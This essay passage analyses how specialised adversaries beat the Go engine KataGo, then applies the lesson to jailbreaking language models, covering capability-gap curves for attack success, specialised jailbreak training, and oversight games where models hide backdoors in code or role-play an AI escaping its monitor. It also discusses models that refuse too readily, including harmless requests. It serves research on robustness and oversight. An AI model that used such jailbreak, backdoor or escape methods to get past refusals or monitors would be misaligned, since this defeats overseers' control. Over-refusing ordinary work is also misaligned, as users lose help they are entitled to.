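The trained attacker usually succeeds with the gift attack at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the difference comes from what KataGo's search has to overlook. The attack works only if KataGo finds the gift attractive enough to play but doesn't read a few moves further in that part of the board, where it would see the danger. The attacker therefore has to balance the value of moves all over the board, which a trained program can probably do more precisely than a person. For the ring capture, the attacker only has to hide the danger in one area. The claim that a human needs neither narrow training nor access therefore holds for the ring capture but, so far, not for every exploit.

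### Finding the exploit

Pelrine learned the ring capture from a specialist, so his games don't show that anyone could have found it without one. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before their attacker did, or who knew that a player could do so consistently.

The attacker found the ring capture in stages, which the team's Go expert traced by looking through games from different points in its training:

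1. Early on, it sometimes won by capturing stones that a weak KataGo had misjudged, but the expert found no consistent plan.
2. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties. It surrounded the group with many stones that KataGo could capture at once. KataGo, when playing without search, failed to notice that its own group was about to run out of liberties. This attack hardly ever worked against 4,096 visits.
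3. From about 270 million steps, it mostly captured rings, but it still struggled against a KataGo that searched.
4. Near 500 million steps, it began setting traps that KataGo had to read further ahead to see, and then it started beating the stronger settings consistently.

About half of its 545 million training steps therefore came after it had found the ring, and much of what it learned then was how to hide the danger. Wang and colleagues measured this by counting the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The average rose from 6.4 moves in 25 wins by an older attacker against KataGo with 1,600 visits to 8.4 in 25 wins by the finished attacker against KataGo with 10 million. Part of the increase could be a selection effect, since a KataGo that searches deeply loses only to well-hidden traps. The researchers expect this effect to be small because the finished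 attacker won about three-quarters of its games against KataGo with 10 million visits.

The later traps were also harder to solve by search. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten decisive positions from the older attacker's wins. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five positions tested from the finished attacker's wins against KataGo with a million visits. KataGo's flaw was the same throughout, but the attacker learned to exploit it in positions where search helped least. Training against one victim seems to have helped most with this.

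Narrow training also made it easier to try bad moves. The attack from the second stage requires giving up most of the board, which an ordinary player would learn to avoid because it loses to almost everyone. An attacker that plays only KataGo doesn't suffer those losses. This would also explain why the attacker that started from KataGo's own network made no progress, since it would have had to unlearn good habits. But that was a single training run, and chance plays a large part in these experiments. The original cyclic-adversary also made little progress against a searching KataGo for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

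Narrow training led to the discovery, but the attacker also had a million practice games, a fixed opponent and access to the network. No experiment has separated these factors, so it is unclear whether narrow training was necessary. Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods which train a population of players might find such attacks automatically and train the engine to resist them. These methods may also involve specialisation, since AlphaStar's league relied on exploiters that trained only against its main agents.

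Later discoveries needed less specialisation. Once the ring capture was public, Go players online found new kinds of ring that fooled KataGo, and Wu added them to its training. Pelrine, who needed more than 20 attempts to copy the ring attack, added an idea of his own. His final threat against the ring also served another purpose, which may have made KataGo more likely to miss the danger. The program he was copying doesn't seem to use threats with a second purpose.

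### Carrying it out

General skill still matters once a player knows the exploit. Wang and colleagues analysed ten games that the cyclic-adversary lost to KataGo. In all ten, it had got KataGo to form a ring, or a ring with only one stone missing, and in four it missed a chance to capture the ring. To explain these misses, the researchers suggest that, as well as wrongly predicting KataGo's moves, the attacker may misjudge rings itself or may be too weak at Go to avoid frequent blunders.

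In the other six games the attacker never had a clear chance, because KataGo captured some of the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another of its groups. KataGo may not have detected the danger even then, since the moves that saved it were mostly ones any player might make to finish off a won game. In all ten games, the part of the plan that depended on KataGo's flaw worked or nearly worked. The attacker lost in the fighting that followed, where a stronger player would have had a better chance.

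A second set of games shows roughly how much these mistakes affected the attacker's win rate. The attacker lost 9 of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of the nine it had reached a winning position. Winning those five would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%. Better predictions needn't take much more compute, since simulating KataGo's search with only 100 visits corrected three of the five mistakes. This would add about 60,000 visits per move, compared with KataGo's million.

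Searching beyond 600 visits didn't help the attacker, even though it made these mistakes. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that its strategy doesn't benefit from reading further ahead. Another possible reason is that its search used an inaccurate model of KataGo. If the attacker models KataGo as playing without search, more visits may only lead it to rate a plan more highly when KataGo will refute it.

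Much of the attacker's skill is in its network rather than its search. Without search, one attacker still won 13% of its games, and one of the two others that Tseng and colleagues tested won 29%. With 64 visits, the three attackers won between 55% and 91% of their games, and one did as well as it had with 600.

A human has to supply this skill in some other way. When Pelrine used the attack with the large ring, he had to make the inner group big, but not so big that KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to other stones. He also kept plenty of liberties on the groups around the ring, so that KataGo couldn't escape by capturing one of them. And he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, which he failed to do in his one loss to JBXKata005. These are ordinary Go skills, and we can't tell from his games whether a beginner who had studied the same records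 would have enough of them. The cyclic-adversary succeeds with a beginner's rank, but only after a million games of practice at this one task.

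## Whether a stronger victim is safe from weak specialists

A perfect Go player would be safe from any specialist. White gets 6.5 extra points, so no game can end in a draw, and perfect play must win for one colour. A perfect player wins every game with that colour, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time if the players alternate colours. KataGo isn't perfect, but one might expect an engine to become safer as it gets closer to perfect play. Solly, the Liar's Poker program, did lose less to its attackers after more training.

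### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues make the most developed argument for this expectation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). They propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height on the top represents general strength, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles. The few strategies at the bottom tip lose to nearly all others, mostly because they are designed to lose. The middle contains many styles of play, each good against some and bad against others. Near the upper tip, skill decides most games and style matters little.

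In the simplest version, all strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. From the top down, the layers get larger up to some point and then smaller again.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle is very wide. They imagine players who use their opening moves to signal an identity number. Both players look up the two numbers in a shared table that lists who is supposed to win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one huge cycle, as long as the players can finish signalling before the game is decided. In Go, each player can send about 1,000 bits by placing stones on its own half of the board, and either player can still resign afterwards. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

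The strategies in this cycle are weak players because they lose games on purpose, by prior arrangement. The proof shows only that the middle is wide. The evidence that the top is narrow comes mainly from experiments with small games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, 3-by-3 Hex, and Go on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards. The researchers built about 1,000 players per game from two standard search methods, varying the search depth and the random choices, and included some players that try to lose.

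Real results don't divide into neat layers, so the researchers sorted the players into "Nash clusters". The top cluster contains every player with a positive probability in the same kind of equilibrium that Nash averaging uses. Removing those players and finding a new equilibrium among the rest gives the next cluster, and so on. Each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any cluster below it, although a member may lose to a player from a lower cluster.

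In all the small games that people actually play, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends. In Colonel Blotto, a game from the theory literature in which players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, the clusters kept growing with strength. A table of 900 players from AlphaStar's league also had the shape of a spinning top, but Czarnecki and colleagues caution that this partly reflects how AlphaStar trained.

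If full-size Go has this shape, an engine as strong as KataGo should have few rivals that beat it as part of a cycle, and in the layered version it should never lose to a player far below it. The theory also suggests that self-play works better as an engine gets stronger, because fewer styles of play are left to cover.

### A beginner in the top cluster

Wang and colleagues present their attacker as evidence against this picture. It doesn't fit the layered version, if "beats" means winning most games. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the attacker. A player can't be in a higher layer than one who beats it, so all four players in this cycle must share a layer. A layer that holds both KataGo and a novice covers nearly the whole range of human skill.

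The looser version still holds, but it offers little protection. In the earlier example with a professional added, the top Nash cluster consists of KataGo, the professional and the attacker. The novice is in the second cluster, despite beating the attacker in 10 games out of 11. Even a small cluster can contain a program with a beginner's rank, and one such opponent would be enough to cause trouble for KataGo's owner.

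The experiments were very unlikely to find such an opponent, because none of the sampled players had trained against a particular victim and the boards were too small for the ring capture. Wang and colleagues report that the cyclic-adversary builds its rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12. Czarnecki and colleagues knew that training can produce very weak strategies that still beat the opponents they trained against. They mention the exploits people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

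Another defense of the hypothesis is that KataGo was further from the top than its record suggested. This seems right if the top means perfect play. KataGo misjudged positions that an amateur can read, and its record didn't show this because those positions hardly ever arose. But nobody can measure an engine's distance from perfect play on a full-size board, so the owner of a strong engine can't use the hypothesis to judge whether it is strong enough to be safe. Finding that out requires testing attacks on stronger victims.

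### More search for the same network

The easiest way to strengthen KataGo is to let it examine more positions. The cyclic-adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, or 95.7% when KataGo had the repair against early passing. Against the unrepaired version, its win rate fell to 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million. These last two matches had only 50 games each, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 69% to 91% at one million visits and from about 57% to 84% at ten million. KataGo clearly did better with a million visits than with 4,096, but the further improvement at ten million may be chance.

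The attacker's Elo lead over the unrepaired KataGo fell by about 460 points, from 623 at 4,096 visits to 164 at ten million. The earlier estimate of KataGo's rating assumed that 50 times as many visits adds about 834 points. On that assumption, going from 4,096 visits to ten million should gain KataGo about 1,660 points against ordinary opponents. This comparison is rough, because the assumption is about an older network and extra visits may add less at such high visit counts. Even so, search seems to have helped KataGo much less against this attacker than it normally would.

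Tseng and colleagues make the same comparison more carefully with a measure they call inference-compute robustness, which is how quickly a victim's win rate against a given attacker rises as the victim uses more computation per move. Their benchmark is the engine's results against a copy of itself whose amount of search stays fixed. None of the defended engines they tested came close to this benchmark against the most effective attackers, though several did fairly well against the others.

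The attacker's win rate could fall as KataGo searches more even if KataGo hasn't learned to recognize the danger. Wang and colleagues give three other possible reasons: the attacker predicts KataGo's moves less accurately, it is facing a kind of opponent it hasn't trained on, and KataGo may form fewer rings.

The team's tests on decisive positions show that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. Ten of the positions came from the older attacker's wins, where KataGo had chosen losing moves with 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in seven with 250,000. Six more positions came from games in which the capture followed only three moves after KataGo's last chance. KataGo solved five of these with 500,000 visits, and the sixth took between one million and 2.5 million.

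Against the finished attacker's deeper traps, KataGo failed in all five positions tested, even with a billion visits. That is about 100 times as many as engines use in typical computer tournaments. Ten million visits take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so a billion would take more than four days for a single move. Search alone is therefore not a practical defense, though five positions from lost games can't show how often KataGo would fail with this much search.

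### Training against the ring

In December 2022, Wu began starting some of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, only 0.08% of games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network playing with 32 visits, and only 119 of 2,050 when the network used almost no search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,154.9 GPU-days against the newer networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000 visits. It still used the ring capture, in a slightly different form. Training on rings had made KataGo harder to attack, since the original attacker needed only 750 GPU-days from scratch to win 65% of its games against the repaired 2022 KataGo.

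Tseng and colleagues then tested attackers against stronger KataGo networks and two further defences, the nine-round arms race and the transformer program. The table gives each attacker's training compute, including that of its ancestors, as a share of the victim's.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Attacker | Win rate | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | Original cyclic-adversary | 97% | 10% |
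| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained on rings | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift attack | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained on rings | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Same attacker | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Large rings | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Same attacker | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after the arms race | 4,096 | Final attacker of the race | 59% | 26% |
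| KataGo after the arms race | 65,536 | Same attacker | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after the arms race | 512 | New attacker from an early checkpoint | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after the arms race | 512 | New attacker from the cyclic-adversary | 91% | 9% |
| Transformer program | 512 | Original cyclic-adversary | 2.5% | 393% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | Retrained on rings | 78% | 467% |

The official KataGo networks in the table didn't get steadily safer, though their total training compute nearly doubled between 2022 and May 2024. At 4,096 visits, the best attacker's win rate fell from 97% to 47% against the May 2023 network, then rose to 65% against the December 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 one. The May 2023 network may have been unusually hard to beat, or its attacker may only have stopped training too early. The May 2024 network also lost more often than the December 2023 network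 at 65,536 visits, even though Wu had by then added positions from both December attacks to its training.

New attacks didn't take steadily more compute to train either. The attacker that beat the May 2023 network took 1,155 GPU-days of new training. The ring attackers against the December 2023 and May 2024 networks both started from that attacker and took a further 1,098 and 293 GPU-days, respectively. The drop to 293 may be due to luck or to a different training schedule, which raised the victim's strength in larger steps. But it suggests that what an attacker learns about one network remains useful against its stronger successors.

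### An arms race and a different network

In the arms race, Tseng and colleagues had KataGo play 18% of its training games against the current attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win over 95% of its games against that attacker with 256 visits, and with enough search it also kept beating earlier attackers. But the next attacker would find another ring that worked, so training on one form of the ring evidently didn't prepare KataGo for the next. To a human, the new rings differed only slightly from the old ones and were no harder to defend against.

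The final KataGo did become harder to beat when it searched deeply. One new attacker, which started from an early checkpoint and had never played the versions from the middle of the race, won more than 60% of its games against KataGo with 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days. The original cyclic-adversary had needed longer to beat the 2022 network at comparable settings. But after 1,401 GPU-days, the new attacker's progress stalled, and it won only 4% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker that started from the finished cyclic-adversary also failed against deep search.

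Only the attacker that had trained through all nine rounds still won often at 65,536 visits, and its training took 7,337 GPU-days. A team that tested the final KataGo with only the two new attackers at 4,096 visits would have concluded that the defence worked.

The transformer program tested whether the design of KataGo's network causes the flaw. KataGo and the other engines known to misjudge rings use, or probably use, convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu was over 70% confident that such networks pass liberty counts from stone to stone, a shortcut that works in more than 99.9% of cases but fails on rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might have avoided the shortcut.

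A program without the convolutional design still lost, even with twice as much search as it needs to play at about the level of the best humans, so that design can't be the only cause. However, the program is weaker than KataGo, so its losses are better evidence about network design than about whether added strength helps.

ResTNet, a mixed design described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, has done better. It alternates transformer and convolutional blocks, partly because most programs of this type misread rings. Tseng and colleagues, discussing an earlier paper on ResTNet, say that it beats a convolutional network of similar size and handles a set of ring positions better, but remains vulnerable to them. Here general strength and resistance to the ring did improve together, presumably because both benefit from a better view of the whole board.

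### Newer engines

The newest KataGo network in these experiments is from May 2024, and engines have improved since then. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a transformer network for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that learned through self-play. In matches of 2,000 games at three time limits, the engine was over 100 Elo points stronger with the new network than with a convolutional one of about the same size. By comparison, Stockfish, which has long dominated computer chess, gained about 46 points from 14 months of work. Leela also beat Stockfish in the final of a computer chess cup.

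These are large gains for a top engine, but they come from games against engines that were trying to play well, so they don't show how Leela would do against an opponent trained only to beat it. A gain of 100 points would also make little difference against an attacker as successful as the cyclic-adversary. If the gain applied in full, the attacker's 97.3% win rate would drop to about 95%. If the gain came entirely from better play in ordinary positions, the win rate might not change.

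### Fewer flaws, or harder ones

A stronger engine may have fewer flaws, or its flaws may take more effort to find or more skill to exploit. Any of these could lower the attacker's win rate, but they protect the engine in different ways.

A little search removes some flaws, such as the passing trick. Search also handles the gift attack fairly well. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that KataGo's network misses something only two or three moves ahead, so a modest search can find it. The ring flaw is harder to remove because the danger may lie much further ahead and because, as Wu points out, what KataGo learns about large groups in normal play doesn't carry over well enough to rings.

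Counting the remaining flaws is harder. Wu expects any one attacker to find one or two kinds of ring that the engine misjudges, more or less by chance, and then concentrate on those without finding the many others. An engine that withstands ten attackers may still have flaws that none of them found. For example, the original attacker's 50 straight losses to the May 2023 network showed only that this attacker no longer worked.

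Making an engine's flaws harder to find protects it mainly from whoever has to find them first. Wang and colleagues needed more compute for each gain in win rate against the retrained KataGo, and they think that with much more training of this kind, exploiting it might take too much compute to be practical. But once somebody has found an exploit, others can start from it. This is why the attack on the May 2024 network needed comparatively little new training. Pelrine needed only game records to learn the original ring capture.

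The more skill a flaw takes to exploit, the longer the victim is protected, because reading about an attack doesn't give someone the skill to carry it out. Even Pelrine struggled to copy some of the later attacks, and a beginner would presumably find them harder still. This helps against human imitators but much less against trained programs, which can practise a single trick for a million games without learning to play the rest of Go well.

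## General capability and specialist training in attackers of language models

In Go, the attacker and the victim play the same game, but in an attack on a language model they have different tasks. The attacker, which may be a person or another model, tries to persuade the victim to do something that the victim's developers trained it to refuse. Researchers call this a jailbreak. The victim has to refuse while still helping with ordinary requests. Calling the attacker "weaker" usually means that it scores lower on some general test, which measures neither the ability to persuade nor the ability to resist persuasion.

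Success is also measured differently. In Go, every game counts toward the attacker's win rate, while studies of language models often give the attacker many tries and count the attack as a success if one of them works. The cyclic-adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a much lower rate than against KataGo. If it had needed only one win in 25 games, and each game had the same independent chance, it would have succeeded 79% of the time. Its 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo would have become 59%. The same rule would hardly help GnuGo, whose estimated chance of beating the AlphaZero replica was one in 177,000 per game, or about one in 7,000 over 25 games.

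### How success depends on the gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov and colleagues measured how attack success changes with the capability gap, the difference between attacker and victim on a general benchmark. The first version covered more than 500 pairs of models. An extended version, published in 2026 as *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, covers more than 600, with 22 attackers and 29 victims. The pattern has large exceptions, so "trends" describes it better than "laws".

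The attackers were language models imitating human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. The researchers measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the victim was more capable than the attacker.

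They summarise the pattern with a curve that uses logits. The logit of a share p is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An exam score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of 1, and 88% has a logit of 2. The gap is the attacker's logit minus the victim's, so it is positive when the attacker scored higher. Logits give more weight to differences near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.2, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. This is reasonable because the second increase halves the number of wrong answers.

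The fitted curve is

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Each additional unit of gap multiplies the attacker's odds of success by about 5.6. On the Elo scale, that would be a lead of 300 points. For a victim that scores 50% on the exam, the curve gives these success rates:

| Gap | Attacker's exam score | Success with an intercept of −0.79 | Success with an intercept of +0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 73% | 72% | 93% |
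| 0 | 50% | 31% | 69% |
| −1 | 27% | 7% | 28% |

The last column is included because the sign of the intercept is in doubt. Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each victim, and most of those lines have positive intercepts. That is hard to reconcile with the overall curve's intercept of −0.79. A few very resistant victims could have pulled the overall figure below zero, or the formula may be meant to subtract the intercept instead of adding it. The sign of the slope is not in doubt, and with either sign for the intercept, an attacker one unit behind its victim fails on most requests.

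An attacker that fails on most requests may still be useful, whereas a Go player who loses most games loses the match. At a 7% success rate, the attacker would succeed on three or four of the 50 requests, which is enough for someone who needs only one harmful answer and doesn't mind which.

In Go, 50% is a natural dividing line between the weaker and the stronger side, because two equal players who take turns with the colours each win half their games. Attacks on language models have no such line. The 31% success rate at a gap of zero depends on how hard the 50 requests were and on the limit of 25 attempts. If attempts were independent and every request equally hard, 31% after 25 attempts would mean a chance of about 1.5% per attempt. Reaching 50% would then take 46 attempts at a gap of zero, 14 at +1, and about 220 at −1. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from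 earlier refusals, and some requests may never succeed. But the calculation shows that an attacker can partly make up for a lack of ability by making more attempts, which helped the weak Go players much less.

The result for any single pair also depends a good deal on chance. With 50 requests, a true success rate of 31% could easily produce a measured rate between about 18% and 44%. The curve is steadier because it draws on hundreds of pairs.

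Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers of fixed ability, such as humans, may become ineffective as models improve. According to the curve, an attacker that scores 73% on the exam would succeed on 72% of requests against a victim that scores 50%, 31% against one that scores 73%, 7% against one that scores 88%, and fewer than 2% against one that scores 95%. This forecast assumes that the attacker doesn't change at all, making no more attempts and using no new tricks. It also relies on exam scores near the maximum, where a few badly written questions can noticeably change a model's logit.

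### What the exam score misses

Early models from Meta's Llama family resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predict, probably because Meta trained them to refuse very readily, although this can't be confirmed from the scores alone. They were mediocre in general but unusually good at resisting attacks, which makes them roughly the reverse of KataGo.

A victim model may resist attacks because it recognises harmful requests, or because it refuses many requests, including harmless ones. A model that refused every request, for example, would be safe from jailbreaks but useless. The attacker's success rate can't distinguish these two cases, so one would also have to measure how often each victim refuses ordinary requests.

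The Llama exceptions matter for the main result too. Newer models tend to know more, and their developers have usually also had more practice at training models to refuse. If attacks succeed less often against victims with higher exam scores, either change could be the reason. The exam score looks like a good predictor of resistance because the two changes happen together in most model families. It predicted resistance badly for the early Llama models, where they did not.

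Comparing different attackers against the same victim avoids this difficulty, since the victim's training stays the same. The finding that more capable models make better attackers is therefore more reliable than the finding that more capable victims are safer. It still isn't completely reliable, because attackers differ in more than knowledge. For example, some models refuse to take part in attacks, so a low success rate could reflect unwillingness rather than a lack of skill.

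Attackers' success tracked their exam scores in the social sciences more closely than their scores in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This fits the idea that attacking a language model is largely a matter of persuasion, and Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. But answering exam questions about psychology is very different from persuading someone, and 22 attackers are a small sample for comparing correlations. If 22 unrelated models showed a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.91. These models aren't all unrelated either, since several versions from one developer may share much of their training.

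If success depends on persuasion, the overall exam score predicts it only because models that know more also tend to be more persuasive. A model given extra training only in persuasion would be a specialist, and it would succeed more often than the curve predicts.

### Whether training lifts an attacker off the curve

The curve is compatible with the evidence from Go. The attackers in the capability-gap study were general-purpose models, and a language model that is more capable than such an attacker is usually safe. KataGo likewise beats weaker general players, such as GnuGo or an ordinary human amateur. The cyclic-adversary, which beat KataGo despite having a beginner's rank, had trained specifically against it. Its counterpart would be a small language model that had practised against one victim, perhaps for a million conversations, until it found something that worked.

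Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may miss a jump in success from training a model specifically to attack. They add that trained attackers often do poorly against newer victims, much as the Go attackers often did against versions of KataGo they hadn't trained on. Regularly replacing a model would therefore give its developer some protection, though an attacker could resume training on the replacement.

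To see how large such a jump would have to be, suppose that training adds a fixed amount s to the curve:

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79 + s

An attacker one unit behind its victim would then need an s of about 6.1 to succeed on 97% of requests, the cyclic-adversary's win rate against KataGo. That means training would have to multiply its odds of success by about 450. Training could also change the slope. If the attacker had found a flaw that all victims share, whatever their exam scores, the line would be nearly flat and general strength would offer little protection. The ring capture came close to exploiting such a flaw for some time. It worked against one strong version of KataGo after another, usually after some retraining.

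There is little public evidence about which of these happens. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compare two attackers built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, only one of which had earlier training in jailbreaking. They report that when both had 120 attempts per request, the attacker with this training succeeded more often against all four victims. With a single attempt, it did slightly worse than the other against one of the four.

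This result shows the direction of the effect. The two attackers have the same size and origin, and training on such a narrow task is unlikely to have made one much better at exams. If their exam scores are about equal, the curve predicts equal success for both, and the difference must come from a factor the curve does not include.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. At 120 attempts, the trained attacker's odds of success were about two to four times the untrained attacker's, depending on the victim. The factor of 450 is only a rough standard of comparison, because the curve is for 25 attempts and we can't place either attacker on it. In Go, the cyclic-adversary's odds against KataGo were tens of billions of times better than expected from its rank. That effect is far larger than the one in jailbreaking, even allowing for a large error in the conversion between ratings.

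Hu and colleagues also found that attackers did better when they adapted to one victim and one request at a time. Average success rose from 56% to 72% for the same number of attempts. This roughly doubled the odds of success, which is again a modest gain by the standards of Go. The method is closer to what the Go attackers did, since the gain comes from adjusting to a particular opponent.

The two results concern different kinds of specialisation. Earlier training in jailbreaking helped against four different victims, so it seems to have made the model better at attacking in general. Adapting during an attack makes a model better against the victim it currently faces. Go has no clear equivalent of the general kind, because a program that gets better at beating all sorts of Go players is a better Go player. A language model, by contrast, can specialise in persuading many different victims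 while remaining mediocre at everything else.

If training had raised the attacker's success against every victim by the same amount, the measure of narrowness used for Go would not identify it as a specialist. But comparing its success as an attacker with its exam score, or with its results as a victim, would show the specialisation.

Results from one team attacking one set of models can't settle the matter. A better test would be to train attackers of several sizes in the same way, measure their exam scores again afterwards, and let them attack both older and newer victims with the same number of attempts as untrained models. If attack success rose as steeply with exam score as it does for untrained models, a larger model would still be a better attacker after the same training, whereas a less steep rise would mean that small specialists were catching up. Comparing results on older and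 newer victims would show how quickly a specialist's advantage wears off.

### Separate ratings for attacking and defending

A model's general strength might predict its skill as a defender better than its skill as an attacker, or the reverse. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) allow for this by giving each model two Elo ratings for the same game, one for each role. They study how well one model can supervise another, and call the defender the Guard and the attacker the Houdini. In each game, they play every Guard against every Houdini and fit the ratings to the results. The ordinary Elo formula then gives a Guard's chance of winning from its Guard rating and its opponent's Houdini rating.

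They then compare these ratings with the models' general Elo. As a stand-in for this they use scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They propose that a rating in a particular role depends on general Elo, g, in three stages:

| General Elo | Rating in the role |
|---|---|
| Up to g1 | Constant at a low level E1 |
| Between g1 and g2 | E1 + α × (g − g1) |
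| From g2 upwards | Constant at a high level E2 |

Below g1, a model is too weak to play the role, and small improvements make no difference. Between g1 and g2, each extra point of general Elo adds α points in the role. Above g2, the model plays as well as the game allows.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and the first to say 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can bring the total to 21. For the same reason, a player who says 11, 6 or 1 earlier in the game can always win. The researchers asked language models to write programs that play the game, and the programs' ratings broadly followed the three stages. Beyond a certain general Elo, the models had found the perfect strategy, so more ability did not improve their programs' play.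 The fit was worse among the weaker models, possibly because Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like.

The games with separate roles were more varied. In Mafia, one player secretly tries to eliminate five villagers while they try to work out who it is. In Debate, models (the Houdinis) argue before a judge (the Guard). In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor.

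| Game | Attacker's rating as general Elo rises | Defender's rating as general Elo rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate, on the main set of questions | Stays about the same | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slightly |
| Wargames | Stays about the same | Rises |

When an attacker's rating hardly changes with general capability, a generally weak attacker does about as well as a strong one. It may beat a stronger defender without being a specialist or knowing of any flaw, because its general weakness doesn't matter for the task. Engels and colleagues found that models of different strength used similar strategies in Wargames, which may be why the stronger ones didn't escape more often. It is unclear whether this would hold outside a role-playing exercise. Describing a clever escape is much easier than carrying one out, and a third model decided what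 happened in the story and whether the AI had escaped.

Backdoor Code shows that general ability can help with one part of an attack and not another. Attackers with a higher general Elo did better because their altered programs were more likely to work as intended. Among programs that worked, the inspector was no more likely to miss the hidden behaviour in those written by stronger models. By contrast, when the cyclic-adversary lost to KataGo, its deception had mostly worked, but it then made ordinary mistakes that let KataGo escape.

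When the two roles have different slopes, the gap in general Elo between attacker and defender also isn't enough to predict the attacker's win rate. Suppose the two are evenly matched when both have a general Elo of 1,000, and each further point of general Elo adds half a point in attack and a full point in defence. If both rise to 1,400, the gap is still zero, but the attacker has gained 200 points and the defender 400, so the attacker wins only 24% of the time. If the slopes were swapped, the attacker would win 76% of the time.

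The capability-gap curve for jailbreaks in effect treats a point of exam score as equally useful to the attacker and the victim. Fitting a separate line for each victim partly avoids this problem, because a victim's resistance can then differ from what its exam score suggests. But forecasting for future models also requires knowing how resistance will change as scores rise, and the four games suggest that this can vary greatly between tasks. The games also used models from early 2025 or before, and the slopes may be different for newer ones.

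Separate ratings for general capability, attack and defence would be a natural way to describe a model trained in jailbreaking. The training raises its attacker rating but may leave its general Elo and defender rating unchanged. The model then lies above the line that relates general Elo to skill in attack, and its distance from the line measures how specialised it is in attack.

An attacker that specialises in one victim is harder to describe in this way. Suppose there are two attackers and two defenders. The specialist beats Defender 1 in 90% of games and Defender 2 in 10%. The ordinary attacker wins half its games against each. If all four pairings are equally common, both attackers win half their games overall and get the same rating. Defender 1 loses 70% of its games and Defender 2 loses 30%, so the ratings predict these results:

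| Pairing | Attacker's actual win rate | Attacker's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist against Defender 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Specialist against Defender 2 | 10% | 30% |
| Ordinary attacker against Defender 1 | 50% | 70% |
| Ordinary attacker against Defender 2 | 50% | 30% |

All four predictions are off by 20 percentage points. The ratings make the two attackers look identical and make Defender 1 look weak in general, although only the specialist beats it more than half the time. A developer who relied on these ratings might deploy Defender 2 as the safer model. That would be right if the specialist stayed the same, but the ratings don't indicate what would happen if it started training against Defender 2.
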